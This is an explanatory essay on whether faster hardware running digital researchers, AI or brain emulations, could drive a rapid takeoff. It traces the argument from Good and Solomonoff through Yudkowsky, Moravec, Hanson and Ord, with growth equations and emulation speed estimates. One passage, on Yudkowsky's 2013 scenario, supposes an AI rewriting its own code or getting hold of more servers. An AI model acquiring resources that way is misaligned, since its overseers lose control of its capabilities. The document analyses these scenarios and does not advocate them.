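# Could Faster Thinking and Faster Computers Drive a Rapid Transition After Human-Level AI or Brain Emulation?

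## The argument and its origins

The speed-up loop is a hypothetical feedback cycle between computers and the researchers who improve them. Today those researchers are people, who do not think faster when computers get faster. Researchers that were software would, and they might then produce the next, still faster computers sooner. Some writers have concluded that minds far beyond any human's could appear within a few years of the first software researcher. Sceptics expect factories and laboratory work, or the growing difficulty of the research, to stall the loop.

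Computers calculate with chips, thin pieces of silicon that carry many tiny electrical switches called transistors. The factories that make chips are called fabs. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a typical chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. It describes the industry's record, which nothing in physics guarantees. *Singularity draft review* (2005) reports that the count rose from under a thousand to hundreds of millions over forty years, or roughly one doubling every two years. People also use the name more loosely. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom states Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. The difference matters for the speed-up loop, because a chip with twice the transistors may run two programs side by side without running either of them any faster.

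Human-level AI or whole brain emulation could fill the researcher's role. Human-level AI here means AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled human researcher. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes emulation as a close simulation of the brain's internal processes that need only reproduce behaviour approximately.

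Suppose a team of engineers exists as software and needs two years to design a computer twice as fast as the one it runs on. If the work requires only thinking and the team moves to each new computer, it will finish its next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. Each design still takes the engineers two years of subjective time, which is time measured by how much thinking a mind has done. A mind running at 10 times human speed lives ten subjective years per calendar year.

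### Five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument rests on the following claims.

1. Digital researchers can do the research that improves computers. They have to do nearly all of it, since any part left to people proceeds at human speed. AI's present record in chip research is the nearest thing to a direct test.
2. They think faster on faster computers. What counts is serial speed, meaning how fast one mind gets through steps that must follow one another. This turns on how fast digital minds could think, and on whether new chips raise that speed or only the number of minds.
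3. Progress depends on subjective research time, not calendar time. Even then, each doubling must not cost too much more thought than the last. If every doubling of speed took twice as much research as the one before, the faster researchers would only keep level. The history of research effort behind better chips bears on this.
4. Physical steps do not set the pace. If each generation spent six months in a fab however fast its designers thought, the loop could never turn more than twice a year. Simulation in place of experiments, the time it takes to make a chip, and nanotechnology as a quicker way to manufacture all matter here.
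5. There is much room for improvement. A loop that began close to the physical limits on computers would stop after a few turns, however quick those turns were.

These premises can fail by degrees. If fabs are slow, the feedback loop continues, but only at the pace of the fabs. If there is little room left for improvement, progress could speed up briefly and then stop at a modest ceiling. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that speeding up human thought cannot speed up progress very much, because slower processes will soon limit it. This objection directly challenges the fourth premise.

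Engineers have long used computers to design computers, so one might also ask why the loop has not taken off already. The same guide gives a comparable example. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster, and its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but far too weak to notice. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a man who buys a $10,000 bond, plans to spend the $500 it pays every year, and believes he understands compound interest. Chip engineers are in a somewhat similar position, because better computers give them better tools but don't make their brains faster.

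### From Good to Chalmers

The idea of machines that design better machines is older than the idea of the speed-up loop. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and he expected people to then hand over every problem of science and technology to machines. His better-known 1965 paper gave the explosion its usual name, the intelligence explosion. In that paper, skill at design drives the explosion. Good also expected computers to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but in a passage quoted on organism.earth he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well, with a great many operations going on at once.

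Chalmers traces the argument from speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. This is slightly generous, because the loop in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) adds researchers without making each one faster. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. He thought that about ten years after the first machine with human problem-solving ability, there could be ten thousand copies of it, with a total capacity close to that of the whole computer science community. With twice as many researchers, costs would halve every two years instead of four, which would pay for more artificial researchers, and so on. His equations reach infinity in finite time, but he wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100. He also recognized that the argument was weak in one place.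 Computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who made "singularity" the common word for this subject, drew attention to speed itself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. (At that ratio, one week for the guards is about 19,000 years for the prisoner.) Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and was not very impressed by it. He doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. "Strong superhumanity" would require a mind of better quality, and he thought this was the better guide to the future, although most speculation was about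 the weak kind.

The compact form of the speed-up loop comes from an essay of 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk. Chalmers quotes it under the title "Staring at the Singularity"; Yudkowsky himself later called it "Staring Into the Singularity". The premise is one line: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Two years after AIs match humans, their speed doubles. It doubles again one year later, then after six months, three months, a month and a half. The intervals add up to four years:

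2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After five doublings the AIs think at 32 times human speed, and the four-year mark is six weeks away. After ten they think at 1,024 times human speed, with about a day and a half to go. In the model the doublings never stop, so speed passes every finite value before the four years are up. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which a model's quantity reaches infinity in finite time, and the model must fail by then. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the word, puts infinite progress last, and remarks that few if any people find it plausible. He also warns against dismissing the whole subject as unphysical because one version of it contains an infinity. A model can describe growth well within a limited range even if it fails beyond it.

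When Yudkowsky posted a short version to the Extropians mailing list in November 1996, objections came quickly. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that somebody would have to show that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. For human researchers, a subjective year and a calendar year are the same length, so the record of Moore's law cannot show whether progress depends on subjective or calendar time. Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl (1996), disputed even the argument's starting point. He wrote in the same thread that computers were already in a "saturation zone", and that chips would reach the limits of the optical process that prints their circuits and then have to wait for nanotechnology.

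Yudkowsky did not defend the series for long. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback. He said it was not plausible as a scenario, because nothing justified an endless run of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he also called the series a "pessimistic projection", because it leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. According to Chalmers, the essay now carries the label "obsolete", and Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse its argument from hardware trends or its estimate of a singularity by 2021.

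Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, faster processing makes the designers faster, so each design cycle takes less time than the last. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, or they could happen together. If a machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the pattern holds indefinitely, both speed and intelligence outgrow every bound within four calendar years. Chalmers grants that physics prevents the pattern from holding indefinitely, but argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stops at those limits could still go very far beyond us. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter draws the same distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012),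 which also quotes Yudkowsky's lines.

### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Research could speed up because the researchers think faster, because there are more of them, or because they are better at it. A thousand researchers at human speed and one researcher at a thousand times human speed both put in a thousand years of work per calendar year. On work that splits into independent pieces, the thousand do as well as the one, or better, since they bring more than one point of view. On a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, the fast researcher finishes much sooner. Solomonoff himself expected the advantage to come from size. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that a machine with many times one person's capacity would outproduce the same capacity split among separate people, because its parts could share everything, while people can share only what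 they can put into words.

In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant points out that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years with no change in the "cycle speed" of human brains. Larger populations and accumulated knowledge presumably caused much of this acceleration, so faster thinking is not the only way to speed up progress. This history doesn't show what faster minds would add, because nobody has had them.

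Emulation is the cleanest case for studying the speed-up loop. An emulation of a good chip designer has, by construction, the abilities of a good chip designer. Run it on a computer ten times as fast and the same person has ten times as long to think, with no need for a theory of what superhuman intelligence would be like. With AI, faster hardware tends to arrive alongside better programs and larger models, and it becomes hard to say which of them did the work. In practice emulations would not stay so tidy. Anyone who can run one copy can run many, and Bostrom, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises him, expects emulations to become easier to improve once engineers can edit them as software. Even copying alone could do a lot. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a model by Hanson in which emulated workers, none of them smarter than a living human, bring the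 doubling time of the world economy down to the order of months. (Doubling time is the calendar time a quantity takes to double.)

The speed-up loop runs through hardware, so its generation time, the calendar time for one cycle, includes designing, building and switching on a new computer. In the software loop, AI improves AI programs and training methods while the hardware stays fixed, so no new chips have to be made. The most explosive scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper depends on this difference. In it, an AI rewrites its own code, or gets hold of more servers, and gains a great deal before anyone has to build a new chip factory. Which loop would start first is a matter for forecasts, but the two affect each other. A more efficient program makes a mind think faster on the same chip, and a faster chip shortens many software experiments.

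### What "rapid" means

Bostrom's scale, the most widely used, classifies a "takeoff" by how long it takes to get from a machine of roughly human-level intelligence to one whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present-day humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* and *Superintelligence 6* both give his categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* did not find his case convincing, and identified the move from rising effort on AI to explosive growth as the most controversial step.

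Others define fast and slow takeoffs differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow, so Yudkowsky's four-year series is moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow on theirs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses an economic definition, quoted by AI Impacts, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) focuses on the amount of progress, suggesting that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century's worth in a few years.

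For a loop that runs through hardware, most of the live dispute is about takeoffs within Bostrom's moderate band. The loop starts from a doubling time of a year and a half or two, and a takeoff in hours would require building new computers within hours, which depends far more on manufacturing than on thought. Calendar time also doesn't show how much people can do to keep up. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes to measure takeoff by the useful safety work humanity can finish before superintelligence arrives, since a tool that made every computer scientist 100 times as effective would let them do much more in a short calendar interval. In Yudkowsky's series, digital researchers get two subjective years in every generation, even the one that lasts only six weeks for people outside.

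## The equations of the feedback loop

In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, progress comes in jumps, as the researchers finish a computer, move onto it, and begin the next. Most other models of the loop are smooth and use differential equations, which give a quantity's rate of growth in terms of its current size. The simplest is dA/dt = kA, where dA/dt is the rate at which A grows and k is a constant. A then grows exponentially, like money in a savings account, and each doubling takes the same length of time. If the rate rises more than in proportion to A, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A may reach infinity on a definite date.

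These equations all assume that faster researchers would speed up the making of computers, so they can't establish it. They show how strong the feedback must be before growth runs away, and fairly weak feedback is enough.

### Machines join the research community

Solomonoff's model has two moving quantities. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The second, x, is the amount of computing a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. A constant budget buys new machine researchers:

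dc/dt = Rx

R is the budget, measured by how much of a human-sized community one year's spending would buy at the starting price. With R = 1, a year's money buys machines equal to all the human computer scientists. With R = 0.1, it buys a tenth of that. The researchers in turn make computing cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the rate of change of ln x is the percentage growth rate of x. In the second equation, that growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that people alone would double computing per dollar every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

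The two equations combine into one. In a short time dt, x grows by Acx·dt and c grows by Rx·dt, so x gains Ac/R for every unit that c gains. Adding up those gains from c = 1 gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and putting this into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice as big grows four times as fast. Its size reaches infinity in finite time for any positive budget. Solomonoff gave waiting times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Solving the equation gives about 4.52, 11.0 and 21.4 years, and Sandberg repeats the small error in his survey. The budget matters surprisingly little, since with a hundredth of the money the wait is less than five times as long.

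Solomonoff's forecast used the middle case, R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years for forty years, they would cost about $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1. The community then doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and reaches a hundred times after about 10.9. If the machines did no research and computing kept getting cheaper at the old rate, the same money would still buy a community 4.3 times the original size by year eleven. Most of the feedback's effect therefore comes very late. In the model, the community reaches his cautious growth factor of 100 only six weeks before its size becomes infinite, and he expected the equations to fail during that stretch.

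The second equation is the weak point. Under it, a community a hundred times as large improves computers a hundred times as fast, without duplicating work, waiting for other groups' results, or facing harder problems.

### How little feedback is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and scaled both so that no constants appear. He began with V = exp(W), meaning that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people working unaided add knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows at a rate equal to their speed, dW/dt = V, and speed goes to infinity in finite time.

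The version he thought most realistic keeps the people at work while the computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Time runs from large negative values up to the singularity at t = 0. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, and the singularity follows exactly one of the old doubling times later, which would be two years if computers had been doubling in speed every two years. Two years before V = 1, computers would be contributing a third as much as people, and their speed would be growing a third faster than the old trend. An observer could easily mistake this for unusually good progress by chip companies.

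Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had based it on separate inventions that multiply one another's effects. For example, a better algorithm halves the work, a better layout doubles the computing from each circuit, and a better manufacturing process fits in twice as many circuits. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge takes computing too. So he tried slower-growing functions. The singularity remained with V = exp(√W), and also when he replaced the square root with the fourth root. The curve became exponential only at V = W, where speed is proportional to knowledge. V = W² again produced a singularity. That assumption isn't outlandish, since it would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

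When V = W, doubling the world's knowledge doubles the rate at which new knowledge accumulates, but the next doubling requires twice as much new knowledge, so it takes as long as the last. When V = W², doubling knowledge quadruples that rate, while the next doubling still requires only twice as much new knowledge, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

In a second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec located the boundary more precisely. He considered a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power. A power of 2 gives a singularity after one unit of time, where the unit is how long x would take to grow about 2.7-fold at its starting proportional rate. A power of 1.1 gives one after ten units, and a power of 1.01 after a hundred. The singularity comes later as the power approaches 1, but it disappears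 only at 1 itself. He then tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), where the growth rate rises only slightly faster than x. This gives a double exponential, x = exp(exp(t) − 1), which does not reach infinity in finite time.

For any increase that could physically happen, an equation without a singularity may grow far faster than one with a singularity. After five units of time, growth with a power of 1.01, which has a singularity, has multiplied x by about 170, hardly more than the 150 of a plain exponential. The double exponential, which has no singularity, has multiplied x by about 10⁶⁴. Whether an equation has a singularity depends on what happens as x goes to infinity, which no real computer will reach.

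The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who discussed the equations with Moravec and Vinge, preferred the logarithmic form. Sandberg quotes him as reasoning that if a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, its total value to n users grows as n log n. This gives some reason to choose that function over another. Kurzweil also found infinite knowledge implausible in a finite world, but that objection applies to a model only near its singularity.

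### Replacing calendar time with subjective time

In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* of December 2008, Yudkowsky returned to the loop and wrote it in a form that works for any pattern of progress. Let R be the research curve, which relates time spent on research to the speed of the resulting computers. For human researchers, speed s after t years is R(t), and under Moore's law R is an exponential. Now run the researchers on the chips they design. Progress then depends on y, the subjective time they have lived through, so the speed of computers is R(y). But the speed of the computers is also the rate at which the researchers accumulate subjective time. Hence

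dy/dt = R(y)

With R(y) = exp(y), the solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the finite time C.

Yudkowsky did not need R to be exponential, and diminishing returns to research are represented by its shape. In one of his examples, human chip makers would have made no progress from 2020 until a breakthrough in 2030. The software researchers get stuck at the same place and need ten subjective years to get past it. If they think at 100 times human speed by then, people outside see a delay of about five weeks. If R goes flat for good, speed stops growing, and Yudkowsky told a commenter that a system of this kind could stay in a bottleneck for a billion years. If R rises only in a straight line, each doubling of speed takes twice as much thought as the last, and the result is steady exponential growth, as in Moravec's case of V = W.

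The loop runs faster when it is written as a smooth equation. With an initial doubling time of eighteen months, the waits between jumps are eighteen months, nine months, four and a half and so on, which add up to three years. The smooth equation reaches infinity in about 2.2 years from the same starting point, because its researchers benefit from each slight improvement at once instead of waiting for a finished computer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter argues that if the original argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

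The substitution requires much more than thought to run on subjective time. Yudkowsky supposed that everyone on the planet ran on the chips, including the customers and investors who pay for the factories, and that robots gave them hands and senses that sped up at the same pace. He also supposed that Moore's law had not yet hit physical limits, and that chips with more parallel circuits would still make an emulated brain faster, since brains are highly parallel. He wrote that if hands and senses were the limiting factor, one should use a research curve for those instead. Because the equation assumes that the factories speed up too, it does not show that fast minds can get around slow factories.

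He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". Some of what he left out would make growth faster, such as running more researchers as computing got cheaper, or editing the emulations to make them more intelligent. He also admitted that it wasn't clear how a civilization could end up in computer time. He meant the scenario only to illustrate the difference between using computers and running on them.

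### Would better computers speed up Intel?

To test for strong feedback, Yudkowsky proposed changing the computers engineers use and seeing how the rate of progress changes. Suppose engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so they couldn't learn how the chips worked. Writing in 2008, he guessed that "not all that much happens" either way, and that Moore's law would have a doubling time of seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. He thought Intel probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and chip factories, so computing was not what limited its engineers' progress.

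Researchers who are themselves software would respond very differently. If they were given chips from six doublings ahead, but no new knowledge, they would do everything 64 times as fast. They might notice the change only because the planets would seem to move more slowly across the sky.

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him. A commenter who signed as Jed, and who said he had worked there for two years in process engineering (the development of manufacturing methods), replied that more computing power speeds up progress, and that the relationship is probably close to linear. He said that designers depend on physically realistic simulations to find the circuits that limit a chip's speed, and that better simulations let them leave less safety margin. Intel generally could not make up for slow processors by buying more of them, because few people could write software that ran well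 on large numbers at once. When Yudkowsky asked for a figure, Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles run hundreds of times faster. He assumed they would have no effect on the manufacturing process. He called this assumption very conservative, but noted that process development takes a lot of physical experiments, many of which would not go any faster.

Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel relied so heavily on simulating physics. Jed's account is one person's recollection, with numbers he made up as he went, but it changes what the thought experiment shows. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so on Jed's cautious assumption, Moore's law in the strict sense might barely respond to better computers. Yudkowsky had guessed the same, but the reason would be the experiments, not that computing was unimportant.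 That reason weakens the speed-up loop more. Engineers who ran on their own chips would still have to wait for the same experiments, so moving them into software would help by much less than a factor of 64. Another commenter similarly argued that the cost and scale of fabs would limit how much Intel could gain from faster design.

Hanson, who had also objected to the 1996 version, complained in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items usually found in even the simplest standard growth models. Those models typically include capital (machines and buildings) and labour, and track how much of each goes into research, while Yudkowsky's equation uses computer speed to represent all of this. Hanson also pointed out that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating.

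Hanson was right about the omission, but adding the missing factors does not necessarily remove the singularity. Sandberg describes a growth model with capital, labour and technology in which growth can still become infinite with a fixed population. This happens if the exponents that measure how strongly existing technology and capital each contribute to new technology add up to more than 1. The fuller model therefore makes the dispute about measurable quantities. It also includes the need for somebody to save and invest the money for each new generation of factories, which the simpler model leaves out.

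### Generation time

In all the smooth equations, each improvement instantly helps to produce the next, but a real loop has a delay. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps because the sound takes time to cross the room. At thirty metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so listeners can treat the rise as continuous. Toby Ord uses this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) to argue that treating growth as continuous is unsafe for loops whose steps last months or years. His central quantity is the generation time, which is the length of each step.

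If every trip around the loop takes at least six months, only a finite number of trips can be completed by any given date. Each trip raises computer speed by a finite amount, so the speed at that date is also finite. For speed to become infinite by a fixed date, infinitely many trips would have to be completed before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the first trip takes one year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, the total time still grows without limit, and no singularity occurs. If each trip instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes. He proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the quantity that grows has no upper bound. Even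 enormous improvements on each trip therefore don't produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly, while tiny and diminishing improvements do if the times shrink fast enough and the improvements add up without limit.

This changes the assumptions each earlier model needs. In Yudkowsky's series, faster computers shorten the next trip directly, so the generation time falls towards zero. Ord credits Solomonoff with the same kind of loop, with waits of two years, one year and half a year. But Solomonoff's equations add researchers, and more researchers shorten a trip only if they can divide up the work. Otherwise they might come back with a much better design, but no sooner.

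Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each trip around the loop takes six months, and computer speed doubles on the first trip, quadruples on the second and increases sixteenfold on the third. The doubling time then drops from six months to three and then to six weeks. If the pattern continues, the doubling time will approach zero, but there will never be a singularity, because the loop still completes only two trips a year.

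Other recent work on delays agrees. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study the software loop and find that any fixed delay before improvements take effect, however short, prevents the model from reaching infinity. Growth is instead double-exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by a constant factor in every delay period, and that factor equals the returns to research (how many times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once). With their illustrative value of about 1.39 and a delay of six months, the number of orders of magnitude gained would nearly double each year. They also let improvements arrive at random, which, unlike the delay, does not change the threshold for a singularity. The singularity then has a range of possible dates, and as it approaches, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays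 constant as a proportion of that time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the delay becomes the limit as the amount of research per unit of time grows, though difficulty coordinating or dividing the work could set in earlier.

### Ten doublings, worked through

Ten doublings make a computer 1,024 times as fast. At a constant two years each, they take twenty years. If each takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series, all ten take a day and a half less than four years. If the times still halve but no doubling can take less than six months, because of the fab or for some other reason, the first takes two years, the second takes one, and the remaining eight take half a year each, which adds up to seven years.

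The floor adds three years here, and the delay grows with further doublings. The next ten would take another day and a half without the floor and another five years with it. A lower floor adds less delay. If a generation could take as little as one month, the first ten doublings would take about 4.3 years.

On the seven-year path, though, the researchers are idle most of the time. During the tenth generation they think at 512 times human speed, so the six months last 256 subjective years, but the design takes them only two. Suppose they can use the spare time to go straight to a much better design, at the same rate of one doubling per two subjective years. The first three generations go as before and end after three and a half years with computers eight times as fast. The fourth gives the researchers four subjective years, enough for two doublings. The fifth gives them sixteen, enough for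 eight more, so computers pass the thousand-fold mark after four and a half years.

| Assumption | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes two years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Each takes half as long as the last | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| The same, but never less than six months | 7 years | 12 years |
| Six-month floor, with spare time spent on bigger steps | 4.5 years | 5 years |

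The last row shows why a floor on generation time rules out a singularity but still allows growth faster than any exponential. If every trip around the loop adds the same amount of speed, growth is linear. If every trip multiplies speed by the same factor, growth is exponential. If that factor keeps rising, growth is faster than any exponential, and Ord shows that this happens whenever the gain per trip rises more than in proportion to what the loop has already achieved. He concludes that such growth without a singularity is an oddity in the smooth equations but the normal result of strong feedback once one allows for delays.

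It is doubtful that chip designers could take such big steps. To fit eight doublings into one generation, they would have to work out in advance what engineers have so far learned partly by making the intermediate chips and seeing what went wrong. If every doubling requires a physical product to learn from, the seven-year row is the better guide. If thought and simulation can replace most of that learning, the loop could come close to the pace of Yudkowsky's series despite a slow fab. Much of the disagreement about the speed-up loop is over which of these two rows is more realistic, and the equations can't be used to settle that.

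### What the growth would look like

Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and progress is exponential at the human pace. As machines take over, the generation time falls, and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Then the generation time reaches its minimum. If each trip around the loop still improves the technology by about the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at the machines' pace. Finally the technology approaches some ceiling and growth levels off. The seven-year path goes through the first three phases. It starts at one doubling every two years, speeds up for about three years, and settles at two doublings a year.

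Ord thinks a floor of this kind is especially likely because the quickest loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI system better. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if nothing else changes. Training methods take months to improve, and he estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. A loop that depends on hardware includes some of the slowest steps on his list and would gain the most from shortening them.

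His results also imply that no finite record of AI progress can show whether a feedback loop has a singularity, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow as exp(0.05t²), with t in months, and would always stay finite, even though such accelerating growth leads to a singularity in the usual smooth models. Ord therefore suggests that the leading AI companies should report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

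Progress is somewhat easier to measure for the speed-up loop than for AI in general, because thinking speed has a natural unit, subjective years per calendar year. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs, for example, improve roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. But these models measure only how much thinking gets done. Ord calls the recent ones, which treat AI as labour that becomes cheaper to run, models of a "labour explosion", and says that an actual intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model.

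He also warns against taking too much comfort from the absence of a singularity. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, progress would follow the same curve as before, but each year would still bring what used to be a decade of progress.

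## How fast digital minds could think

The speed-up loop works only if better computers make digital researchers think faster. This depends on what kind of program the researcher is and what has improved about the computer. Emulations could in theory reach a million times human speed, but a 2024 simulation with as many neurons (nerve cells) as a human brain ran at 1/120 of real time. Language models, the text-producing programs behind most current AI systems, can already write hundreds of times faster than people talk to themselves.

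### A million times human speed

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which are slow but all work at once. A processor is fast but does far fewer things at a time, so it has to simulate neurons in turn. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) describes a single cheap, working chip that simulates the nervous system of a fruit fly. Its 42 circuits update about 167,000 neurons, so each circuit updates roughly 4,000 of them for every ten-thousandth of a second of simulated time. With twice as many circuits, each would have half as many neurons to update, and the simulation could run up to twice as fast for about twice the price.

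Hanson expects the same of emulated people, whom he calls "ems". Over a wide range of speeds, an em that thinks ten times as fast should cost about ten times as much per calendar year, and so about the same per subjective year. He calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed. He estimates this speed in two ways in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*.

One estimate of how fast an emulation could run compares signal speeds in brains and computers. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delays set the limit, an emulation on brain-sized hardware could run at most that many times faster than a brain. An emulation on smaller hardware could run proportionally faster.

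Another estimate starts from how long a neuron takes to react, usually at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, more than 10 billion times faster. If a program could work out within 10,000 of those switching times whether a neuron fires, a brain emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, two subjective years of chip design would take about a minute.

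Hanson assumed the figure of 10,000 because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many steps. He also assumed that energy and cooling would be cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using, and expected a lower top cheap speed if they weren't. According to *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, each 1% increase in speed above the top cheap speed raises the cost by more than 1%, and the cost approaches infinity as speed nears a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

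Moving data between processors becomes harder as a simulated brain runs faster, even at speeds that are cheap to reach. Suppose each processor simulates one cube of the brain. To run the brain 1,000 times as fast, engineers use 1,000 times as many processors, each simulating a cube with a thousandth of the volume. Each cube's surface area shrinks only to a hundredth, and signals cross it 1,000 times as often, so each processor has to exchange ten times as much data per second. Long nerve fibres between distant regions make this worse. The cost of moving data should therefore rise somewhat faster than speed, though the cost of arithmetic may well rise only in proportion to it.

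### What an emulation needs

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues could not narrow this range in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, because nobody yet knows which biological details matter. El Capitan, a supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, can do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Counting arithmetic alone, it could run an emulation at the bottom of the range at over 1,000 times human speed. At the top of the range, running one emulation at human speed would take more than 500 billion such machines.

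The 2025 report also works through two cases. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with their own electrical dynamics, and its synapses (the connections between neurons) briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Emulating a human brain either way would require a very large computing cluster, though one within reach of the biggest AI companies. But neither version includes the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so these emulations couldn't form new memories and would make little progress designing chips, however fast they thought.

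Arithmetic is no longer the main difficulty in simulating a brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China that used about 14,000 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel). It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate, and the GPUs spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The model was also simpler than a real brain. It averaged 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain.

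A larger simulation tests Hanson's claim about cost more directly. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Using four times as many machines made the whole-brain simulation run almost 3.8 times as fast (94% of the ideal speed-up), which is close to proportional. For half a brain, using eight times as many machines made it run only about 5.7 times as fast (71% of the ideal), because the computers finished their calculations before the messages had arrived.

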